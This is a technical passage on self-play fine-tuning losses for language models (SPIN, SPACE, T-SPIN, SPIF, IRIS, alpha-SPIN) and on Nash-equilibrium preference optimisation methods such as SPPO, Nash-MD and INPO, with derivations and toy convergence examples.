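The logistic loss is strictly convex, so the two sides are equal only if $g = 0$ for every pair. That requires the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_t$ to be the same for all answers, and since both distributions sum to one, $\pi_\theta = \pi_t$. The current model is therefore the only minimiser. SPIN's theorem already shows that a model matching the data is a minimum, and this argument adds that there is no other. A linear loss, which SPIN does not use, would make the average zero for every policy and the objective flat.

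In the example, a matched model and the dataset give the same answer in 68% of pairs, and these pairs add a constant to the loss. The other 32% contain one A and one B, and A is the dataset's answer in half of them. If training at $\lambda = 1$ moved the log-odds of A by one in either direction, the loss would rise from 0.693 to 0.732.

Part of the confusion may come from notation. In the SPACE paper, Wang and colleagues write SPIN's loss as a difference of two losses, $\ell(r(y)) - \ell(r(y'))$, where $r$ is the reward. In that form, the two terms would cancel for every policy when the distributions match. Chen and colleagues instead apply $\ell$ to the difference of the rewards, as does the T-SPIN paper. Liao and colleagues argue that the objective becomes constant at the optimum because the gap there is zero for all pairs. But a zero gap at one setting of the parameters does not make the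 loss flat around it, and the gap is also zero for all pairs at the start of every round, when $\pi_\theta = \pi_t$, however poor the model is.

The SPACE paper extends the argument to a self-play version of IPO, with the loss $\mathbb{E}[(g - m)^2]$ for a fixed target margin $m$. When the distributions match, the loss equals $\mathbb{E}[g^2] + m^2$, which is again minimized only at the current model.

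### Sampling noise near the target

The model can still drift when the training signal is weak. As the model's distribution approaches that of the data, the expected gradient shrinks to zero, but the gradient from each pair does not. At the start of a round, every pair pushes the probability of its dataset answer up and that of its generated answer down with weight $\lambda/2$, and these pushes cancel only when averaged over many pairs.

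Suppose the model in the example already matches the dataset and trains on 1,000 pairs. About 320 of them contain one A and one B. By chance, A might be the dataset's answer in 169 of these and B in 151, which is one standard deviation from an even split. Minimizing the loss exactly on this sample fits the chance imbalance and moves the log-odds of A by $\log(169/151)/\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, the model's probability of A rises from 80% to 81.7%. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the value in most of the original SPIN rounds, it rises to 92.5%, and the opposite split would lower it to 56.5%.

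Sampling noise can move a model that has nothing left to learn, and a small $\lambda$ magnifies the movement. Real training stops well before the exact minimum, which limits the damage, but the optimiser makes it worse. Wang and colleagues use RMSProp, which divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. As the gradients shrink near the target, the steps therefore keep much of their length while their direction becomes mostly random.

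If this explanation is right, the remedies are more generated answers per prompt, a larger $\lambda$ or fewer steps, which differ from the remedies for a flat loss. One could test the explanation by having the starting model write the "dataset" answers as well. Any change in scores over the following rounds could then come only from noise.

Published runs also probably don't get close enough to the data for either explanation to apply. Wang and colleagues report in the T-SPIN paper that during iterations 1 and 2 of SPIN, the dataset's answers had a lower average log-likelihood than the generated ones. If the two kinds of answer had come from the same distribution, the averages would have been about equal.

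### SPACE: classifying each answer separately

SPACE stands for self-play via noise contrastive estimation. Noise contrastive estimation is a statistical method from 2010 that learns a distribution by training a classifier to tell its samples from those of a known "noise" distribution. In SPACE the noise distribution is the previous iterate. If there are $\mu$ generated answers for every dataset answer, and $\pi_\theta$ is taken as the model of the dataset, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an answer $y$ came from the dataset as $\pi_\theta(y)/(\pi_\theta(y) + \mu\pi_t(y))$. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the loss is

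$$L_{\text{SPACE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\theta(y) + \mu \pi_t(y)}\right] - \mu\, \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t}\left[\log \frac{\mu \pi_t(y')}{\pi_\theta(y') + \mu \pi_t(y')}\right].$$

The first term falls when the dataset's answers become more probable, and the second falls when generated answers become less probable. Neither term compares two answers. If a generated answer is identical to the dataset's and $\mu = 1$, the two terms have opposite effects on its probability, which balance exactly at $\pi_\theta(y) = \pi_t(y)$. An identical pair therefore keeps the answer's probability at $\pi_t(y)$, whereas in SPIN it has no effect.

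Wang and colleagues prove that the minimum of this loss is the data distribution, and that a model that has reached it stays there. The gradient pushes the log-probability of an answer in proportion to $p_{\text{data}}(y) - \pi_\theta(y)$, so the push stops when the two agree. (Their theorem prints the opponent's probability in place of $\pi_\theta(y)$, but the proof in their appendix has the correct version.) The proof that the model stays there replaces $y'$ with $y$ once the distributions match. This is harmless for SPACE because its loss is a sum of two separate averages, so the pairing of answers doesn't matter. SPIN's loss does depend on the pairing, and the same substitution leads to the mistaken claim that the loss is flat.

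SPIN with $\lambda = 1$ shares these guarantees, since an exact round also reaches the data distribution and later rounds stay there. If $\mu = 1$ as well, the two losses have the same gradient at the start of a round and the same curvature near a matched model, so they are equally sensitive to sampling noise there. An experiment that compares SPACE with SPIN at $\lambda = 0.1$ therefore changes both the form of the loss and its scale.

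SPIN and SPACE differ mainly later in a round. Suppose that the log-ratio of the dataset's answer has fallen to $-2$ and that of the generated answer to $-8$. Because the gap between them is 6, SPIN at $\lambda = 1$ gives the pair a weight of only 0.25%, so it does almost nothing about the dataset answer's loss of probability. SPACE gives the dataset's answer a weight of 88% and the generated one a weight of 0.03%, so it pushes the dataset's answer back up. This is a good reason to expect SPACE to prevent both answers from declining together, and it does not depend on the vanishing-gap argument.

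### T-SPIN: dropping the reference and adding a third answer

SPIN rewards an answer for becoming more probable than it was under the previous iterate, but generation depends only on the current probability. Suppose that training raises a dataset answer from 1% to 2% and lowers a generated answer from 20% to 10%. With $\lambda = 1$ the rewards are $+0.69$ and $-0.69$, yet the generated answer is still five times as likely. The reference is fixed within a round, so a single answer's reward rises and falls with its probability, but reward and probability can rank two answers differently.

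Wang and colleagues call this a misalignment between training and generation. At iteration 1 of their SPIN run, the dataset answer had the higher reward but the lower likelihood in nearly half of the pairs. That proportion is not in itself a fault, because even if a model matched the dataset perfectly, both answers would be draws from the same distribution, and the dataset answer would be the less likely one in about half of the pairs.

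T-SPIN removes the reference from the score by replacing the opponent's KL penalty with an entropy bonus. The opponent maximises $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[f(y)] + \tau H(\pi)$, where the entropy $H(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log \pi(y)]$ measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. The solution is $\pi(y) \propto e^{f(y)/\tau}$, so the score that corresponds to a policy $\pi_\theta$ is $\tau \log \pi_\theta(y)$. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform distribution over answers.

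The second change adds an answer $y_0$ from the initial model, which stays the same through all iterations. The loss is

$$L_{\text{T-SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\tau \log \pi_\theta(y) - \tau \log \pi_\theta(y')\big) + \kappa\, \ell\big(\tau \log \pi_\theta(y') - \tau \log \pi_\theta(y_0)\big)\Big].$$

The first term ranks the dataset's answer above the current model's, and the second ranks the current model's answer above the initial model's. The defaults are $\tau = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, except in the first round, when $y'$ and $y_0$ come from the same model and $\kappa = 0$. The second term is meant to keep providing a useful training signal after the first term's signal has weakened.

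The paper contains no theorem that T-SPIN comes to rest at the data distribution, and in general it does not. The exact minimum of the first term alone is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\right)^{1/\tau}.$$

SPIN multiplies the old policy by a factor of this kind, whereas T-SPIN replaces the old policy with such a factor. Once the model matches the data, the ratio is one for every answer, so the next exact round of T-SPIN makes all answers equally likely. The table shows the probability of A after each exact round.

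| Objective | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN with $\lambda = 1$, or SPACE | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| T-SPIN without the third answer | 80.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| T-SPIN with $\kappa = 0.1$ from round 2 | 80.0% | 54.1% | 75.1% | 59.3% | 71.9% |

The third answer does have a stabilising effect here. Because the initial model is uniform, the second term on its own would leave the current policy unchanged, so it damps the swings. They die out with the probability of A at 66.7%, which gives odds of 2 to 1 instead of the dataset's 4 to 1. The first term remains active throughout, so the damping is not caused by that term vanishing.

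Real rounds are far too short to reach these exact minima, so the table does not predict swings in a T-SPIN run. It shows that any stability in practice comes from the small steps and the third answer, not from a minimum at the data. In the T-SPIN paper's own comparison, the version without the third answer scored lower and less steadily.

Dropping the reference also makes the loss sensitive to length. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so at an average of $-1$ per token, a 300-token answer scores $-300$ and a 100-token answer scores $-100$. A pair keeps nearly full weight throughout training if the dataset's answer is the longer one, however well the model has learned it, and has almost no weight from the start if the dataset's answer is the shorter one. In SPIN, the reference cancels most of this difference.

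### SPIF: bounding the reward

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* attributes SPIN's instability to its unbounded reward. The paper reports that SPIN's gradient norm began near $10^4$ and collapsed to about $10^{-4}$ during training. Very large gaps would explain this collapse, since the logistic loss is almost flat there. A vanishing gap would not, because each pair still has half its maximum weight at a gap of zero. If the other factors in the gradient stayed the same, a fall of eight orders of magnitude would correspond to a scaled gap of about 19.

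The proposed method, SPIF (self-play imitation fine-tuning), adds a penalty on the squared reward. For a current policy $\pi_t$, the reward player maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r] - \frac{c}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[r^2] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r^2]\Big).$$

Each answer contributes separately to this sum, so setting its derivative to zero gives the best reward directly:

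$$r(y) = \frac{1}{c} \cdot \frac{p_{\text{data}}(y) - \pi_t(y)}{p_{\text{data}}(y) + \pi_t(y)}.$$

The fraction lies between $-1$ and $1$, so the reward lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. The maximum value of the objective is a form of chi-squared divergence, which measures how far two distributions are apart by squared differences in probability. Substituting SPIN's log-ratio for the reward turns the problem into least squares:

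$$L_{\text{SPIF}} = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \frac1c\right)^2\right] + \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t}\left[\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y')}{\pi_t(y')} + \frac1c\right)^2\right] + \frac{\zeta}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_t}\right)^2\right].$$

The first term pulls the rewards of the dataset's answers towards $1/c$, and the second pulls those of generated answers towards $-1/c$. The last term, averaged over both kinds of answer, discourages large changes in one round. Multiplied out, the loss is the linear SPIN loss plus squared penalties. The linear part gives the direction of an SFT step, and the squares give the loss a lower bound, which linear SPIN lacks. Unlike the logistic loss, the squares also penalize rewards that go past their targets.

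The data distribution is a fixed point, because the best reward is zero for every answer once the distributions match. When the two answers in a pair are identical, their targets of $1/c$ and $-1/c$ average to zero, so the pair holds the model in place, as in SPACE. With $\lambda = c = 1$ and no last term, successive rounds solved exactly in the example take the probability of A to 66.0%, 73.4%, 76.9% and 78.5%, without overshooting.

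However, the policy can still change a lot when the reward is bounded. A reward of $1/c$ corresponds to a log-ratio of $1/(c\lambda)$, so at $c = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ an answer whose reward reached that target would become about 22,000 times as probable. Without the last term, if $c\lambda$ is below one quarter, exact rounds close to the data overshoot and move away from it. The bound helps only with suitable constants, much as SPIN's exact update converges only with a suitable $\lambda$.

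### IRIS: changing the divergence during training

Liao and colleagues start from the idea that different measures of distance suit different stages of training. They associate SPIN with the KL divergence, SPACE with the Jensen-Shannon divergence and SPIF with chi-squared. Their method, IRIS, uses the Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order $a$ that includes KL in the limit $a \to 1$ and is closely related to chi-squared at $a = 2$. (The Jensen-Shannon divergence is not a member at any order, so the link with SPACE is only an analogy.) With $r(y) = \log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_t(y))$, the loss is

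$$L_{\text{IRIS}} = -\frac{1}{a-1} \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[e^{(a-1)\, r(y)}\big] + \frac1a \log \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t}\big[e^{a\, r(y')}\big].$$

Like SPACE, this objective has one term for the dataset's answers and one for generated answers. Each term is a kind of average whose gradient weights answers exponentially. For order $a$ and an answer with log-ratio $r$, the weight is proportional to $e^{(a-1)r}$ if the answer is from the dataset and $e^{ar}$ if it is generated. Orders above 1 give more weight to dataset answers that have gained probability, and orders below 1 to those that have lost it. Every order gives more weight to generated answers that the model has made more probable. A generated answer with a log-ratio of 3 counts about 8,100 times as much as one with a log-ratio of zero at order 3, and about 20 times as much at order 1.

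Liao and colleagues prove with Hölder's inequality that the data distribution minimises this loss at every order. A round that minimises the loss exactly therefore recovers that distribution for any $a$. The order can affect only the path training takes to get there and how noisy it is, which the theorem does not address.

As $a \to 1$, the loss reduces to the SFT loss plus a constant, although the paper presents this limit as SPIN's regime. The limiting loss is $-\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[r] + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[e^r]$. Its second term is zero because $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[e^r]$ is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y)$ over all answers, which is always one. The first term is the SFT loss plus a constant. With exact averages, a schedule that moves the order $a$ towards 1 as the model improves therefore gradually returns to SFT.

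The averages in the loss are over answers to the same prompt, but the experiments generate only one answer per prompt. The logarithm and the exponential would then undo each other, $a$ would cancel, and the loss would reduce to linear SPIN. The order has an effect only because the implementation normalises the weights within each mini-batch, across answers to different prompts. The same proof covers an average over prompts and answers together, so this change leaves the target the same, but a few pairs with large log-ratios can then dominate a batch.

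IRIS sets the order for each round by the rule $a_t = 1 + c\,\hat D_t$, where $c$ is a scaling constant and $\hat D_t$ is the average reward of the dataset's answers minus that of the generated ones. The paper describes $\hat D_t$ as the gap at the start of the round. Taken literally, that gap is always zero because $\pi_\theta = \pi_t$ at that point, so the order would always be 1. But the published curve for the first round starts near 3 and falls towards 2, so the code must measure the gap differently. A simpler alternative lowers the order from 2.5 to 0.8 on a fixed schedule, without measuring the gap.

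### α-SPIN: slowing the change of opponent

Alami and colleagues suspect that SPIN is unstable because each round starts over with a new opponent and a new reference. Their method, α-SPIN, leaves the form of the loss unchanged. It keeps the reference close to the initial model $\pi_0$ and draws the opponent's answers from several past models.

The reference comes from splitting the KL penalty in two. A share $\alpha$ of it applies to the distance from the previous iterate and the rest to the distance from the initial model. Writing out both divergences and collecting terms gives

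$$\begin{aligned}
\alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)
&= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y) - \alpha \log \pi_t(y) - (1-\alpha) \log \pi_0(y)\big] \\
&= \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{mix}}) - \log Z,
\end{aligned}$$

where

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\, \pi_0(y)^{1-\alpha}}{Z}$$

and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Since $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, the two penalties together are the same as a single penalty towards $\pi_{\text{mix}}$, the geometric mixture of the two models. The DPO derivation works for any reference, so α-SPIN uses the usual loss with the score

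$$s_\theta(y) = \lambda\big[\log \pi_\theta(y) - \alpha \log \pi_t(y) - (1-\alpha) \log \pi_0(y)\big].$$

The constant $\log Z$ cancels between the two answers, so the loss needs only the log-probabilities from two frozen models, which are easy to compute. The method reduces to SPIN at $\alpha = 1$ and keeps the reference fixed at $\alpha = 0$. Alami and colleagues found that with $\alpha$ below 0.8, the model stayed too close to its starting point to improve much, and they report results for $\alpha = 0.95$.

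The extra term moves the resting point away from the data and towards the initial model. If the opponent is the last iterate, exact rounds with $\alpha = 0.95$ and $\lambda = 1$ settle at 78.9% in the example instead of 80%. Surprisingly, the term does not reduce overshooting. Each exact round multiplies the distance from the resting point, in log-odds, by $\alpha - 1/\lambda$, compared with $1 - 1/\lambda$ for SPIN. At $\lambda = 0.5$, SPIN's multiplier is $-1$ and its swings stay the same size, while α-SPIN's multiplier is $-1.05$ and its swings grow. This happens because α-SPIN splits the same total penalty between the previous iterate and the initial model. Keeping the full penalty on the previous iterate and adding a second one for the initial model would shrink the swings.

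For the opponent, Alami and colleagues extend the official SPIN code's mix of two iterates to the last $h$ iterates, or to all of them. Training against all past versions equally is known as fictitious play, after a method for solving games that George Brown published in 1951. Each player responds to the average of the other's past moves instead of the latest one. In a game like the three-answer population, a player who responds only to the last move keeps cycling through the answers, whereas the average changes less with every round. The theory of smoothed fictitious play connects this averaging to regularisation.

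The analogy with SPIN is imperfect because the dataset is fixed and there is no cycle of preferences to break. Another problem, which Alami and colleagues point out, is that the rejected answers come from a mixture of models, while the reference in SPIN's loss is only the latest model. This mismatch already made the two-model mix overshoot the target in the example, and averaging over all past models prolongs the overshoot. With $\lambda = 1$, fictitious play with the latest model as reference raises the probability of A to 80.0%, 89.6%, 92.7% and 93.4% before it begins to fall.

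A consistent version of α-SPIN would draw the rejected answers from the geometric mixture itself, and that is hard. The obvious method is to mix the two models' next-token probabilities geometrically, rescale them to sum to one and continue. The result is a different distribution. Suppose two models each begin an answer with "yes" or "no" equally often. After "yes" both always stop. After "no" the first model adds "thanks" 90% of the time and "sorry" 10%, and the second does the reverse. With equal shares ($\alpha = 0.5$), the unscaled weights of the complete answers are

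- "yes": $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.5$
- "no thanks": $\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.05} = 0.15$
- "no sorry": $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.45} = 0.15$

They sum to 0.8, so the geometric mixture begins with "yes" 62.5% of the time. Mixing token by token begins with "yes" only 50% of the time, because the models agree on the first token and the method cannot account for their later disagreement. Choosing the first token correctly would require summing over every possible continuation, which is impossible for answers of normal length.

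Alami and colleagues tried to avoid this with a generative flow network, a model trained to produce sequences with probability proportional to a given weight. They fine-tuned the previous iterate this way on 1,000 prompts each round, but performance fell from iteration 1 onwards, and they concluded that the sampler needed more work. They also suggested using an ordinary average of the models as both opponent and reference. Sampling from that average only requires picking one of the models at random for each answer, but the loss would no longer correspond to a simple pair of KL penalties.

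## Theory of self-play as a game over preferences

When a preference model judges the answers, training aims for the Nash equilibrium of a game between policies rather than imitating a dataset. The published guarantees differ mainly in whether they apply to the final model or only to the average of all the models produced during training.

### The preference game

Fix a prompt and leave it out of the notation. Let $P(y \succ y')$ be the probability that answer $y$ wins a comparison with $y'$. The two orders add up to one, and an answer ties with itself. For two policies, the win rate is

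$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big].$$

Munos and colleagues read this as a game in which each player picks a policy. One player receives $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ and the other receives the rest, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. The policy they look for is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

John von Neumann's minimax theorem, proved in 1928, implies that such a game has a value, meaning that the highest win rate the first player can guarantee equals the lowest win rate to which the second player can limit the first. Swapping the players leaves this game unchanged, so its value is one half. The policy $\pi^*$ therefore wins at least half the time against every rival, and two players who both use it are in a Nash equilibrium. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann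 and colleagues, 2024) calls $\pi^*$ a minimax winner, a term from social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

The standard way to find an equilibrium is to train two players against each other, which for language models means keeping two large networks in memory and dealing with the instability of adversarial training. Swamy and colleagues prove that one player is enough. Suppose both players start from the same policy and follow the same learning rule. The margin by which $\pi$ beats $\pi'$ is the negative of the margin by which $\pi'$ beats $\pi$, so both players have the same loss and make the same update. They therefore stay identical in every round, which makes the second copy redundant.

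Playing oneself also makes progress easy to measure, because the result is always a tie. Let $\bar\pi$ be the average policy, which picks one of the $T$ iterates at random for each answer. For any fixed rival $\pi$,

$$\frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[P(\pi \succ \pi_t) - P(\pi_t \succ \pi_t)\big] = P(\pi \succ \bar\pi) - \tfrac12.$$

The left side is the learner's average regret, meaning how much better it would have done by using $\pi$ in every round. The right side is the margin by which $\pi$ beats the average policy. Many learning rules drive average regret to zero whatever the opponent does. When any of these rules plays against itself for enough rounds, it produces an average policy that no other policy beats by much.

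### From multiplicative weights to SPPO's loss

SPPO starts from one such rule, the multiplicative-weights update, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire applied to games in 1999:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{y'} \pi_t(y')\, e^{\eta P(y' \succ \pi_t)}.$$

Here $P(y \succ \pi_t)$ is the win rate of $y$ against the current policy's answers, and $\eta$ is the step size. This is also the exact solution of the usual reward objective with the win rate as the reward, the previous iterate as the reference and a KL penalty of weight $1/\eta$. Taking logarithms gives

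$$\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} = \eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t) - \log Z_t.$$

Wu and colleagues turn this equation into a regression. They minimise the squared difference between the two sides over answers from the current policy, with a win rate $\hat P$ estimated from a handful of samples. DPO and IPO remove the normalising constant by subtracting one answer's equation from another's. SPPO keeps each answer separate and replaces $\log Z_t$ with $\eta/2$:

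$$L_{\text{SPPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\Big(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\Big)\right)^2\right].$$

The target is zero for an answer that ties and positive for one that wins. Giving the winning answer its own target guards against its probability falling along with the losing answer's, which can happen in DPO.

The value $\eta/2$ comes from an assumption about the judge. If every comparison between two distinct answers is settled by a fair coin flip, all win rates approach one half as the number of samples grows, and $\log Z_t$ approaches $\eta/2$. If the judge instead ranks the answers strictly from worst to best, the win rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and

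$$\log Z_t \to \log \frac{e^\eta - 1}{\eta}.$$

That is $0.54\eta$ at $\eta = 1$, close to the approximation. At $\eta = 1{,}000$, the value in the SPPO experiments, it is $0.99\eta$, nearly twice the approximation. An answer that wins 70% of the time then has a target of 200, which means its probability must rise by a factor of $e^{200}$. This is impossible for any answer whose probability started above $e^{-200}$, since it would have to exceed 1. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the constant is only sometimes a good approximation and suggest tuning it.

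Their convergence theorem has a similar gap between theory and settings. It assumes that the model can represent every exact update, and with $\eta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ it bounds the duality gap of the average policy by a multiple of $1/\sqrt T$. The proof contains a more telling inequality. Against any rival $\pi$, the average policy wins at least

$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta}}{2\eta} - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_1)}{\eta T}$$

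of the time, where $\pi_1$ is the starting model. With $\eta = 0.1$ the first term is 47.6%. For a rival at a divergence of 100 from the starting model, the second term falls to one percentage point after 100,000 rounds. With $\eta = 1{,}000$ the first term is 0.05%, so the inequality says almost nothing, however many rounds follow. The theorem justifies the shape of the loss, but it doesn't cover three rounds at that step size.

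### A cycle of three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.9. The only equilibrium policy gives each answer with probability one third. If the current policy gives A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, their win rates against it exceed one half by $0.4(b-c)$, $0.4(c-a)$ and $0.4(a-b)$. The figures below follow from the published updates but do not appear in the papers.

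Suppose A starts at 50% and B and C at 25% each. Against this mixture, A wins 50% of the time, B 40% and C 60%. One round of the exact multiplicative-weights update with $\eta = 1$ changes their probabilities to 49.9%, 22.6% and 27.6%. A's probability has hardly changed, but B and C have moved apart, so $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_t)$ has risen from 0.057 to 0.059.

| Round | A | B | C | KL from the equilibrium | Strongest reply |
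|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0.057 | C wins 60.0% |
| 1 | 49.9% | 22.6% | 27.6% | 0.059 | C wins 60.9% |
| 10 | 21.9% | 23.9% | 54.3% | 0.089 | B wins 63.0% |
| 20 | 21.9% | 59.1% | 18.9% | 0.137 | A wins 66.1% |
| 30 | 64.6% | 16.9% | 18.5% | 0.202 | C wins 69.1% |

The favourite changes from A to C to B and back to A, and after a full cycle the policy is further from the equilibrium than at the start. The average of the first 30 policies gives A 33.6%, B 34.9% and C 31.5%, and the strongest reply to this average wins only 51.3% of the time. The average therefore approaches the equilibrium while the last iterate of the same run moves away from it.

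The drift outwards does not depend on the numbers. If the equilibrium gives every answer some probability, every answer must tie against it, so $\pi^*$ also ties against $\pi_t$. Putting this into the update gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_t) = \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\Big[e^{\eta\left(P(y \succ \pi_t) - \frac12\right)}\Big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

The inequality is Jensen's, since the exponent averages zero, and it is strict unless all answers have the same win rate. A smaller step slows the drift without reversing it. At $\eta = 0.1$, a circle takes nearly 300 rounds, and the divergence grows by about 15% with each circle. At $\eta = 1{,}000$, exact rounds would put almost all the probability on C, then on B for two rounds, then on A. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) accordingly classifies SPPO and iterative IPO as methods that diverge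 in the last iterate.

Real prompts also have answers that lose to nearly every other answer, and the equilibrium gives these no probability. While training is still reducing their probability, the model can move closer to the equilibrium. The argument for drift applies to the remaining good answers, and only if preferences among them form a cycle.

### A pull towards the reference policy

Most remedies change the game. Each player pays a KL penalty of strength $\tau$ for straying from a fixed reference policy, so the first player's payoff becomes

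$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Munos and colleagues prove that this regularised game has exactly one equilibrium. It satisfies

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi)/\tau}.$$

The formula resembles the solution behind DPO, but $\pi$ appears on both sides, so the formula doesn't give $\pi$ directly. A greedy method inserts the current policy on the right and takes the result as the next policy. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* that this method is unstable. In the three-answer cycle, each round multiplies a small distance from the equilibrium by about $0.23/\tau$, so the method diverges whenever $\tau$ is below 0.23.

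Online mirror descent adds a second pull, towards the previous iterate:

$$\log \pi_{t+1}(y) = (1-\eta\tau)\log \pi_t(y) + \eta\tau \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \eta P(y \succ \pi_t) + \text{const}.$$

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) says that, as far as is known, the last iterate converges exponentially fast under unrestricted preferences only with this second pull.

We now repeat the example with $\eta = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$, using the starting policy as the reference, as is usual in practice.

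| Round | A | B | C | Strongest reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | C wins 60.0% |
| 10 | 32.6% | 23.5% | 43.9% | B wins 54.5% |
| 20 | 35.1% | 30.3% | 34.6% | C wins 51.9% |
| 30 | 37.0% | 26.0% | 37.0% | C wins 54.4% |
| Limit | 35.8% | 27.3% | 36.9% | C wins 53.4% |

The policy now spirals inwards, and the last iterate converges to the regularised equilibrium, which differs from the original one. Always answering C beats this policy 53.4% of the time, so it loses the 50% guarantee, as Liu and colleagues stress. Although the reference favours A, C ends up slightly more common because an excess of A makes C successful, so the shift is not simply towards the reference. A larger $\tau$ speeds up convergence and moves the limit further from the original equilibrium, as Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) also show in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*.

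### Solving the regularised game

Nash-MD, INPO, MPO and EGPO all compute the new log-probabilities from the previous policy, the reference policy and a set of win rates. The papers use different symbols, so the table uses step size $\eta$ and pull $\tau$ throughout. It omits the normalising constant. The KL divergence in the last column is from the regularised equilibrium to the last iterate.

| Method | New log-probability of an answer | Proven bound on the KL divergence |
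|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | $(1-\eta\tau)\log\pi_t + \eta\tau\log\pi_{\text{ref}} + \eta P(y \succ \pi_t^{\text{mix}})$ | $8/\big(\tau^2(T+1)\big)$ after $T$ rounds |
| INPO | $(1-\eta\tau)\log\pi_t + \eta\tau\log\pi_{\text{ref}} + \eta P(y \succ \pi_t)$ | of order $1/T$ |
| MPO | $\big[\log\pi_t + \eta\tau\log\pi_{\text{ref}} + \eta P(y \succ \pi_t)\big]/(1+\eta\tau)$ | shrinks by $1/(1+\eta\tau)$ per round |
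| EGPO | $(1-\eta\tau)\log\pi_t + \eta\tau\log\pi_{\text{ref}} + \eta P(y \succ \pi_{t+1/2})$ | shrinks by $1-\eta\tau$ per round |

**Nash-MD.** In Munos and colleagues' method, the policy plays against $\pi_t^{\text{mix}} \propto \pi_t^{1-\eta\tau}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\eta\tau}$, a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference. They prove that each round multiplies the KL divergence by at most $1-\eta\tau$ and then adds at most $2\eta^2$. The added term corresponds to an actual error, because with a constant step the policy learns to respond to the mixture instead of to itself. In the example, Nash-MD settles at 34.8%, 26.8% and 38.3%, slightly off the regularised equilibrium. Shrinking the step over time removes the error and gives the bound in the table, which at $\tau = 0.1$ falls below 0.01 only after about 80,000 rounds. The bound does not get worse when the reference policy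 makes some answers very rare, unlike the guarantee that Shani and colleagues proved for mirror descent in 2024.

Drawing whole answers from a geometric mixture is difficult for the same reason as in α-SPIN, so the practical version approximates the mixture. Munos and colleagues tested that version on text summarisation, with PaLM 2 as the judge. The model trained against a mixture with weight 0.125 on the reference beat the pure self-play model in 59% of comparisons, but the model trained with weight 0.25 did so in only 50.4%. They did not tune the methods, and they present the results as an illustration rather than a ranking.

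**INPO.** Zhang and colleagues use plain mirror descent. Their contribution is a loss that needs only the winner and loser of each comparison, with no estimate of any answer's win rate:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - (1-\eta\tau)\log\frac{\pi_t(y_w)}{\pi_t(y_l)} - \eta\tau\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} - \frac{\eta}{2}\right)^2\right].$$

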